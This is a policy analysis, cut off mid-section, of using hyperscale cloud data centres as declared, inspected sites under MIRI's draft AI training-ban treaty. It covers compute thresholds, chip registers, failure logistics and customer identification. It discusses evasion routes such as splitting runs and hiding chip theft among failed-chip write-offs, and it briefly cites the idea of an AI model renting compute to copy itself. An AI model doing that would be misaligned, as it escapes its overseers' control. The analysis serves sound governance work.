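# Hyperscale cloud providers as monitored facilities under an AI training ban

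## The proposed training ban and how the AI cloud is organised

A training ban is a proposed international prohibition on AI training runs above a set amount of computation. One version of the proposal, published in November 2025, would also put nearly all of the world's AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors and instruments could check what the chips are doing. Many of those chips are already in data centers that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and a number of smaller companies run to rent out computing power. The question is whether those data centers could be the monitored sites.

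If hyperscale cloud data centres could serve as monitored facilities, a treaty body would begin with buildings that already have guards, power meters and customer records. Otherwise, states would have to move or switch off the chips, along with the AI services that people now use every day.

### The ban and its thresholds

The demand for a ban comes from a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with techniques like today's. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*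 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. No state has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The articles measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip carries out. The agreement forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. For a run between 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report the run before it starts, give access to the training code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone may do smaller runs without asking. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which includes any further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect.

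These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the Strict Threshold by mid-2025.

Larger groups of chips reach either threshold sooner. The table gives capacity in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The times come from Scher and colleagues, who assume a low-precision number format and chips that run at half their peak speed.

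| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | about 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 11.7 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |

The agreement starts monitoring at the size in the bottom row. Any co-located or networked set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, is a "covered chip cluster" and must be housed at a declared site. The top row matters more for the large cloud companies, because someone who controls 100,000 chips could break the ban in an afternoon. A yearly audit would offer very little protection against this, so Article VII calls for continuous on-site verification.

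The agreement controls chips even though the danger lies in the models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so the agreement limits computation instead. Computation is also easier to police. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement calls software considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas AI chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of them on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

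Computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability because, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Before long, the clusters that needed monitoring might not be in data centers at all. The agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and monitoring can rely on cloud sites only as long as those restrictions hold.

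Governments could also destroy the chips. A state that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues seriously consider this option but reject it because monitored chips can keep running existing AI services. Their notes on Article V let large data centers stay where they are, in private hands, if they accept monitoring. Under Article VII, chips must be turned off and stay off if the treaty body cannot get sufficient assurance about what they are doing.

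### Two drafts, and whom they bind

Two drafts of such a treaty exist, and they share much of their wording. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, sets up an international agency with a 15-member executive council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten to elected members, and most decisions need only a majority. In the November 2025 text, called "the draft agreement" below, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. MIRI acknowledges that the council may never grow beyond those two. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) under the council coordinates declarations, monitoring and inspections, and either council member can veto its decisions.

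The choice of draft matters to cloud companies because, under the November text, a data center in Germany or Singapore would operate under rules that the United States and China can amend together, while other states may only make recommendations. The two texts agree on the size of cluster that needs monitoring. According to a footnote on If Anyone Builds It, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents is twice what the book calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues say it may have to come down to eight. Large cloud sites exceed either number many times over.

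The draft agreement places duties on states. Each Party, meaning each state that has joined, promises not to conduct forbidden training and not to permit it by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes cloud companies. National law would bind the companies themselves. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent, the 1998 act of Congress that bound American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

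The articles refer directly to whoever runs the machines only once, in Article VII, where the verification methods that the CTB may choose from include a declaration of workloads by the "CCC operator" (CCC stands for covered chip cluster). Article II does not define "operator", and no article names a cloud company. Scher and colleagues cite CoreWeave for a rental price and mention Amazon and Google in footnotes about staff numbers. They also include "governing through the cloud" in an appendix of steps that governments could take today, and note in the commentary on Article V that owners of relocated chips could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

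### How the AI cloud works

A cloud company rents out computers housed in data centers, and customers use them over the internet. The smallest relevant unit is the AI chip, or accelerator, which does a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. One such chip, the H100, cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. A server holds several AI chips, often eight. Fast cables join servers into a cluster that can work on a single job. A data center houses the clusters and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. Cloud companies group data centers in the same part of the world into a region, and customers usually choose a region rather than a particular data center.

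The draft agreement covers even small amounts of hardware. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building count as a covered chip cluster, as does one Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 chips.

Some cloud customers rent whole machines, which is called infrastructure as a service. They bring their own software and decide what the chips do, so a forbidden training run on rented hardware would most likely use this kind of service. Others use managed services, where the provider runs the software for training or hosting a model and the customer supplies data and settings. This can also count as training, because the draft agreement treats fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) as a training run. Other customers only send questions to a finished model and receive answers. This is called inference, and it does not change the model's parameters.

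The appendix's phrase about governing through the cloud comes from the title of a study by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024). *Governing Through the Cloud* examined how companies that supply computing could help governments regulate AI. It covers the rental of whole machines and managed services that give customers enough freedom over the hardware, but not access to finished models. Leaving out that access makes sense for a rule about customers, but a rule about sites would need to cover the chips that run finished models, because chips used for this during the day could, with suitable networking, train a model at night.

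Hyperscale providers run very large data centers and rent out computing worldwide. Heim and colleagues list Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent, Apple, ByteDance and Meta as "hyperscalers", though Meta supplies computing mainly to itself. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A colocation landlord owns the building and provides power and cooling, while tenants install their own machines.

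These arrangements can be combined, so that an AI company rents from a hyperscale provider, which rents from a neocloud, whose servers stand in a landlord's hall. It is then unclear who the "CCC operator" is, because the landlord controls the doors and the power supply, the neocloud controls the servers, the hyperscale provider holds the customer's account, and the AI company wrote the code. Heim and colleagues focus on the entities that own and operate data centers, which works well when one company does both. The draft agreement would have to deal with cases that involve several companies. It treats chips in the same place as belonging together, so three unrelated tenants with one eight-chip server each would seem to form a covered chip cluster that nobody operates as a whole.

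Hyperscale providers often use their own computing services. Google, for example, trains models on its own chips in its own data centers. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with such companies, and they insist that a provider must not escape the rules by labelling its computing as internal use. A training ban that relies on providers to monitor their customers would therefore sometimes rely on the companies that most need monitoring.

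Most of the available figures on how concentrated the world's AI computing is come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch's count of the largest sites had reached more than 60 data centers by July 2026, some of them still under construction. Together they hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the AI computing deployed worldwide. China has three of the top 60. The percentage is rough because the count includes unfinished buildings, but a treaty body that monitored only these sites would miss nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing.

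That count of sites doesn't show who owns the computing capacity, but figures by chip designer help a little. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60 percent of total capacity and Google's and Amazon's make up most of the rest, according to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian report on Epoch's data. Nvidia sells to many kinds of buyer, so its share reveals little about who owns the chips. But *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, from Tom's Hardware, describes the big cloud companies' own chips as built for their specific workloads. Google and Amazon therefore probably own a sizable part of the world's AI computing through chips they designed, in addition to any Nvidia chips they have bought. These figures don't show the shares owned by neoclouds, AI companies with their own hardware, or governments.

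Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, it more than doubled in the nine months after the draft agreement came out. The totals are somewhat uncertain. Epoch's world total was just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), while Liang's figures for July imply about 44 million. Seven months of growth at Emberson's rate would give only about 30 million. The two counts may cover different dates or different chips.

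### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies support AI regulation, much as banks verify their customers and watch for suspicious transfers and airlines check passengers' identities. They divide this work into four roles.

As a securer, the provider protects models, data and trade secrets with guards, locks, access controls and firewalls. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used which machines and how much, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it checks whether the customer is who it claims to be, whether the job is training or inference, and how much computation the job has used. As an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off service to customers who break the rules.

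In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that record keeping and cutting off accounts were highly feasible. They thought ordinary security measures would probably stop opportunistic attackers, but not expert ones with money and patience. On verification, they judged that a provider could likely recognise large training jobs and estimate their size, but could not confirm details such as what data went into a model without looking at the customer's code or data.

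Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for a less adversarial setting than a training ban. Their case study was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a domestic measure that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They had in mind customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the draft agreement's Monitored Threshold is low enough to cover a job that 16 chips finish in about a week. In their scheme, the provider sits between an AI company and a regulator to catch what the company might leave out. The bigger difference is that under the draft agreement the governments also distrust each other, and Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. An American provider's records, passed on by the American government, would do little to reassure Beijing. Heim and colleagues regard adoption by many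 countries as essential to their scheme but say they do not explore the international side in detail, especially its legal aspects.

### The case in seven premises

The case for using cloud data centers as declared sites rests on seven premises, which the following sections take in order.

1. The sites can be declared and counted. The CTB has to know which buildings hold covered chip clusters and how many chips are in each. Huge campuses are easy to find, and the doubtful cases are small clusters and shared halls.

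2. Customers can be identified. If nobody knows who controls an account, one developer can cut a forbidden run into pieces and place them under several names or with several providers.

3. The provider can tell what the chips are doing. It does not need to know what a model is for. It does need to tell training from inference and to estimate the computation used, even when a customer tries to make one look like the other.

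4. Outsiders can check this on site. A foreign government has little reason to accept a provider's report unless inspectors can compare it with the machines.

5. Checking need not expose secrets unacceptably. Some exposure is certain, because a run above the Monitored Threshold requires access to its code and data. What counts as acceptable will differ between an AI company, a hospital and an army that rent from the same provider.

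6. The states concerned will allow it. A data center can stand in one country, belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third, and each of the three governments may object to foreign inspectors or foreign orders.

7. The provider will report truthfully. Being able to recognise a forbidden run is one thing. Reporting it may cost the provider a large customer, or incriminate the provider itself.

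One safeguard can sometimes make up for a weakness in another. Thorough inspections would compensate for much dishonest reporting, and false account names would matter less if a provider could recognise every large training run. But a site missing from the register gets no routine inspections, and even if all seven premises hold, they apply only to chips in declared sites. A state could still build a secret cluster elsewhere. To guard against this, the draft agreement relies on intelligence services, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections of suspected sites.

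## Which cloud data centers could be declared sites

A declared site is a facility that meets the duties in Article V of the draft agreement, which lists what a state must do with a covered chip cluster. Article II defines the covered chip cluster, but the agreement has no separate definition of a declared site.

### What a state must declare

A set of AI chips is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either computing capacity (15,824 trillion operations per second) or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if they work on a job together over a network. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that.

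The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website has no memory limit. Scher and colleagues added one to make it harder to split a forbidden run across many small sets of chips. A cluster can reach the memory limit before it reaches the capacity limit. Some H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory, according to *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting failed training jobs, and fourteen of those would exceed the memory limit.

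Inspectors must be able to reach the declared sites that house these clusters, for instance within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state spreads its chips over too many sites to monitor, the CTB can tell it to merge some of the sites.

The state also files a register within 120 days and updates it at least every 90 days. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and any serial numbers, and the connections between them. Before anyone moves AI chips, even within one country, the state must give 14 days' notice and the CTB must approve the move, which inspectors may watch. The version on If Anyone Builds It is more lenient, requiring only that the agency have a chance to observe. Broken chips count as working chips until someone destroys them under supervision and the CTB has a certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell their parts without permission.

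### Converting existing data centers

Scher and colleagues sort existing sites by size in Appendix D of the draft agreement. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if the operator can fit them with tamper-proof monitoring equipment and secure them against chip theft. Otherwise their chips have to move. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents move into a manageable number of larger sites, while their owners keep title to the chips and use them remotely. Appendix D has no explicit rule for sites between these sizes. Authorities would start monitoring them by day 10, and the relocation plan only covers smaller clusters, so these mid-sized sites would presumably stay where they are.

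| Deadline | Clusters (H100-equivalents) | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | above 10,000 | Domestic and foreign personnel arrive and monitoring begins |
| Day 10 | above 1,000 | Authorities have found and begun monitoring them |
| Day 100 | above 100 | All are under monitoring, and clusters below 1,000 are moving |
| Year 2 | above 16 | Authorities have tracked down the remaining covered clusters |

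This timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives each state 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster. A state that followed Appendix D exactly could be in breach from day 121 until some time in the second year. In the notes on Article V, Scher and colleagues consider staged deadlines, which would remove the conflict, but they worry that a slower process would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

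For the big cloud companies, most of the registration work falls in the first ten days. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most of the world's chips quickly because a few large sites hold so many of them, though most clusters will take much longer. They base this estimate on a statistical curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers.

Relocated clusters would have to fit into existing halls with spare power and cooling, or stay switched off until there was room. Hut 8 (2026), a data center developer, announced a lease for part of a Texas campus in May 2026 and expected to deliver the first hall in the third quarter of 2027. New buildings on that schedule would not be ready within 120 days.

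### Buildings on one network

The largest training clusters no longer fit in one building. A cluster of more than 100,000 chips "inevitably spans" several, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta. Meta's engineers designed a network that joins nearby buildings and can grow to hundreds of thousands of chips. A message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack, so they keep each working copy of the model inside one building and have the copies exchange updates across the longer links. This lets one training run fill several data centers.

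Under Article II, those buildings are a single covered cluster. Read literally, the rule might also count all of a provider's AI chips on a continent as one cluster, because cloud companies connect their regions with long-distance cables that carry far more than 25 Gbit/s.

Fast network links make little difference to the status of large buildings, which exceed the limit on their own, but they do affect a provider's small outposts. A room with one eight-chip server would normally be exempt, but a fast link to the rest of the provider's network makes it part of a covered cluster, and the state then has to declare the room or remove the server.

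The register would probably work best with one entry per building and a map of the links between them. A single entry for a whole region would not help an inspector find a particular server, and separate entries without the map could hide that the buildings work as one machine. States have to list connections anyway, and the CTB would need the map if it used its power under Article VII to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips.

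### Halls that mix AI chips with other servers

Under Article V, states should "aim to avoid" keeping AI chips in the same declared facility as other computers, apart from equipment that supports the chips. Scher and colleagues took the idea from START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Cloud companies often mix their computers, so an AI server may share a hall with machines that run shops' websites or hospitals' databases. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that separation isn't strictly necessary and might be more trouble than monitoring a mixed hall.

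Mixed halls are harder to monitor partly because a meter on the whole building would combine the AI chips' consumption with everything else's. The CTB may measure power, heat and network traffic, and separate meters on the AI racks would solve much of this problem. A locked cage around the racks would keep inspectors away from unrelated machines. If the AI racks are scattered around the hall, the provider would first have to group them together, which would be much less disruptive than moving every ordinary server out of the building.

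Agreeing on which machines to declare may be harder. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their definition may also include hardware built for other purposes that could be used effectively for AI, and they list every supercomputer as a covered cluster. A hall of graphics chips used to render films might therefore have to be declared, even if nobody has trained a model there.

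### Four companies on one campus

Hut 8's Beacon Point campus in Texas is a good test of who would be responsible for a declaration. In May 2026, Hut 8 leased 352 megawatts of computing capacity there to a tenant it did not name, in a 15-year deal with a base value of $9.8 billion. In July, the same tenant took another 352 megawatts, according to CNA's *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion AI data center lease*.

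The tenant turned out to be Nvidia. De Andres (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the AI company Anthropic will rent computing capacity on the campus from a neocloud called Lambda. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, which draws on the same report, Hut 8 builds and operates the data center, Nvidia holds the lease, Lambda buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out, and Anthropic uses them. Nvidia is also an investor in Lambda.

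The site is easily big enough to stay where it is. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 352 megawatts could power about 500,000 of them, or perhaps half that number after counting the power used by the rest of each server. But each company would have only part of the information the CTB wants. Hut 8 can see how much power the buildings use and who enters them. Lambda should have the chips' serial numbers, and Anthropic knows what it is running. Nvidia knows which chips it sold, but as leaseholder it may not be involved in running them day to day.

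Article V doesn't require any of these names in the register. A state could submit a complete entry for Beacon Point, with every chip and connection listed, and leave out who owns, leases or uses the machines. The CTB couldn't have relied on public records for this information either, since Nvidia's name became public only months after the first lease. The register should have a space for each of the four roles, even when one company fills several of them.

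At some sites, a fifth company guarantees the rent. Dina (2026) reports in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion in lease payments on data centers it does not own, and describes this as Google's way of selling the AI chips it designs. Another Hut 8 site, intended for Google's chips and Anthropic's use, has such a guarantee. A guarantor doesn't necessarily control any machines, so it has no obvious place in a declaration. But if the CTB ordered a site to switch off and the tenant stopped paying, Google could owe the rent.

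### A few servers in a shared hall

Three unrelated tenants with one eight-chip H100 server each in the same landlord's hall form a covered cluster, but they may not realise it. The first two were within the limit until the third moved in, and they may not know the third is there. The landlord may not know about the cluster either, if tenants install their own machines in locked cabinets.

Sending the third server away might not be allowed, because Article V forbids states to split up chips so that a covered cluster no longer counts as covered. The rule is meant to stop cheating, but it also seems to apply to a landlord who finds the problem and tries to fix it.

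Outside observers probably wouldn't notice such a cluster, because its 24 chips draw only about 17 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues do not count on satellites or power monitoring to find clusters this small. They rely more on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who give up their chips, and police work against smugglers. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) was confident that authorities could find the big data centers but called the smaller ones "sort of unclear". The limit he had in mind then was eight H100-equivalents, which two of these tenants would already exceed.

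Only the landlord can count every tenant's chips, so national law would have to require it to. Tenants would report the AI chips they bring in, and the landlord would report the total. Because chips in the same place count together, a big shared hall might exceed 1,000 H100-equivalents, in which case the chips could stay and the landlord would host the monitoring equipment. If a hall held only 24 chips, their owners would have to move them to a larger site, quite possibly one run by a competitor. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could ease the burden by buying the chips or subsidising electricity at the new site.

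### Replacing failed chips

Even a perfectly declared site would not match its register for long, because AI chips fail often. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, 58.7 percent of them due to problems with the GPUs (the most common type of AI chip), according to the company's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is about 4.6 GPU problems a day. The run used 16,384 H100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, so a site with 100,000 chips would have about 28 GPU problems a day at the same rate.

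Newer figures from Meta are harder to reconcile. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 chips, which would mean about 29 a day at a 100,000-chip site, assuming eight chips per server. But they also estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. About 32 percent of the interruptions in their data came from the GPUs' processors, memory or thermal parts.

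| Failure rate used | Interruptions a day at 100,000 chips | Of which GPU problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 report | 47 | 28 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, rate per server | 29 | 9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, one every 18 minutes | 80 | 25 |

The last column still overstates the number of dead chips, since a restart is often enough. *Leto* cites figures showing that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, but 73 percent in a study with 256 GPUs. At the Llama 3 failure rate, that leaves between 8 and 22 chips a day that need repair or replacement. This range is rough because both percentages cover failures of every kind, and it comes from chips under the strain of a huge training run, which the ban would forbid. Still, it roughly fits the hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month that IBM has seen, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).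 If those percentages refer to eight-chip servers, a 100,000-chip site would lose 8 to 21 servers a day.

The transfer rule can't work if it applies to each failed chip separately. Operators don't know 14 days in advance which chip will break, and the emergency exception covers only safety and security. Waiting 14 days after each failure would also be slow by the industry's standards. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a paper on how failures affect large clusters, assumes in a simulation that failed hardware is back in service in three to five days, though it says this may be optimistic.

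An operator could avoid this problem by keeping spares on site. A 14-day supply would be about 110 to 310 chips, or at most 0.3 percent of the total, and Meta already reserves standby chips to restart large jobs quickly. The operator would give notice of one delivery every two weeks, swap chips as they failed, and lock up the failed ones until inspectors came to watch their destruction. Article VI makes this easier because it creates a presumption that the CTB will approve transfers of AI chips within and between Parties. The agreement would still need to specify that a swap inside a declared site does not count as a transfer.

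Repairs fit the rules less well. According to IBM, many failures need the vendor to fix them. Operators would have to send the hardware away and get it back, with notice and approval each time. A technician who used a good part from one broken server to repair another might be breaking the ban on salvage. The CTB could authorise certain repairs and declare the vendors' workshops as sites. Without such an arrangement, operators would destroy a lot of hardware that they now repair.

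Updating the register every 90 days is too slow for this much turnover. The site would replace roughly 700 to 2,000 chips between updates, so an inspector who came just before the next one would find that many serial numbers that didn't match. Someone could hide a theft among them. Seventeen working H100s are enough for a secret covered cluster, and an operator could write off that many as dead on a day with many failures. The operator should log each swap the same day and give inspectors access to the log. If the operator also keeps spares and destroys dead chips in batches, the rules could work at a 100,000-chip site, though supervising the destruction of several hundred chips a month would take up inspectors' time.

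### Which sites fit, and who signs

The best candidates are large campuses that hold little besides AI chips, especially where one company owns both the buildings and the chips, but even these still need monitoring equipment. The 60 or so largest data centers in Epoch AI's count average roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, including planned capacity, about twenty times the size at which Scher and colleagues would let a site stay in place. Neocloud campuses such as Beacon Point are just as suitable physically, but the companies involved would first have to agree on who is responsible for what.

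General-purpose cloud regions would need more work before they could be declared, because providers would have to group their AI racks, meter them separately and either declare or empty their small outposts. Most small clusters in shared halls can't become declared sites. The first premise, that states can declare and count the sites, is therefore sound for the large campuses but doubtful for the small clusters, where the count depends on landlords and tenants telling the truth.

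The state submits the register to the CTB, but national law has to say which company supplies each entry. The owner of the chips is usually the best choice, since it has the purchase records and will know when a chip fails or leaves. If the owner is only a bank or leasing company, the duty should pass to whoever runs the machines. The landlord should also sign for the power supply, the entrances and the total number of chips in the building. At Beacon Point, Lambda and Hut 8 would sign. The entry would list Nvidia as leaseholder and Anthropic as user, but neither would have to vouch for the chip count.

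## Knowing who the customers are

A register of sites shows where the chips are, but not who is using them. Most cloud halls have many users, who can change without any hardware being moved. Customer identification, or know-your-customer (KYC), is the duty to establish who a customer is and who controls it. A provider that does this can discover that two accounts belong to one company, or that a small firm with a large order is a front for someone else.

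Lawmakers often combine the duty to identify customers with two others, licensing and workload reporting. Licensing lets a government decide whether a provider may serve a particular customer. Workload reporting requires the provider to tell the authorities what kind of job ran and how much computation it used. Both depend on identification, because a licence or report is of little use if the company named on it is a front. But a provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer is computing.

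### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains how American cloud companies could identify the customers who train the most advanced models. Heim later co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, which discusses the same idea.

The scheme starts with a threshold for each customer's total computation. Providers bill by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour), so they can estimate this total from the hours billed and the type of chip. Egan and Heim would set the threshold at about the amount used in GPT-4's training run, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

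For the checks, the company gives the provider its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It also names its key staff and its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. American banking rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it. For each of these people, the provider records a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, and it checks the answers against official registers. The provider also asks in broad terms what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.

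The provider then checks the customer against the government's "high-risk" profiles. Warning signs include appearing on an American sanctions list, money of unclear origin, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than the most advanced models need. The provider reports matches to the Commerce Department, which could order it to pause or end the service. The provider also keeps records of the large customers it served or refused.

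Egan and Heim consider that a customer could be an AI model renting computers to make copies of itself. Partly for this reason, they want providers to verify that every account holder is a legitimate legal entity.

A training ban could reuse most of this, but not the risk profiles. Egan and Heim wrote them largely to keep American chips away from the Chinese military. Under the draft agreement, China would help run the monitoring, and it would be unlikely to accept ties to China as a warning sign. The profiles would have to rely on behaviour instead, such as a new company with no visible business placing a large order, or several accounts paying from the same source.

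### What banks have learned

Egan and Heim borrowed the scheme's structure from anti-money-laundering rules. American banks must identify their customers and those customers' owners, examine riskier customers more closely, watch for unusual activity and report it to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

The banks' experience is only partly encouraging. According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 changed that, but customers also became more evasive. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people divided large sums between days or accounts, a practice called structuring, which Congress eventually made a crime in itself. A developer who split a training run into small orders would be doing much the same thing.

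Criminals also hid behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would help cloud providers find out who was behind these companies. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to the register, so providers can no longer count on it to identify the owners of American shell companies.

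Banking also has international institutions that cloud computing lacks. The Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 in 1989, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Another network, the Egmont Group, lets 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. Egan and Heim wanted a similar body for AI computing. The Coalition Technical Body could take on that job, though it would need to persuade American and Chinese authorities to exchange information about their own companies.

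### What the United States has tried

The US government has been trying to identify cloud customers since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. In October 2023, President Biden extended the idea to AI with Executive Order 14110. It directed Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who trained very large models, by default those above 10^26 FLOP. It also directed Commerce to make foreign resellers of American cloud services verify their own customers' identities.

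Commerce proposed a rule covering both orders in January 2024. It would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and IP addresses, and to identify the beneficial owners. The comment period closed that April. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the main basis for the AI reports, but left his own 2021 order standing. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

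California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers, whom the proposed rule left out. It would have applied to operators of computing clusters with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, which is somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. If a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on only the largest and most expensive models. The California law that replaced it in 2025 imposes no such duties on cloud companies.

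Congress has concentrated on China. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but for years the controls didn't clearly stop those companies from renting them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use in the same way as exports. Under the bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the department could require a licence when a foreign person uses controlled chips over a network and the use could pose a serious risk to national security. The bill doesn't list any identity checks, but a provider would still have to identify its customers to know when it needed a licence.

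The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a matching bill from two Republicans and two Democrats. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but parts of it may survive in other legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip controls to the annual defense bill, including a permanent ban on Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips. A weaker proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

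The US Commerce Department acted without waiting for the Senate. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that gives companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries more than a set amount of computing. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer counts as being from one of these countries if its headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. A data center that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

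This rule comes closest to compulsory customer identification for AI computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that Commerce expects chip exporters to obtain and keep records of the data center's customer checks, including indirect ownership. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Data centers therefore have to check their customers or risk losing chip deliveries.

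The rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. Even if the rule stands, it covers foreign data centers and customers from particular countries. It does not require a provider in Virginia to identify an American startup, even though a training ban would apply to that startup too.

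### What a forbidden run costs

The American measures target very large customers or Chinese ones. A training ban would affect many more people, because many more can afford a training run.

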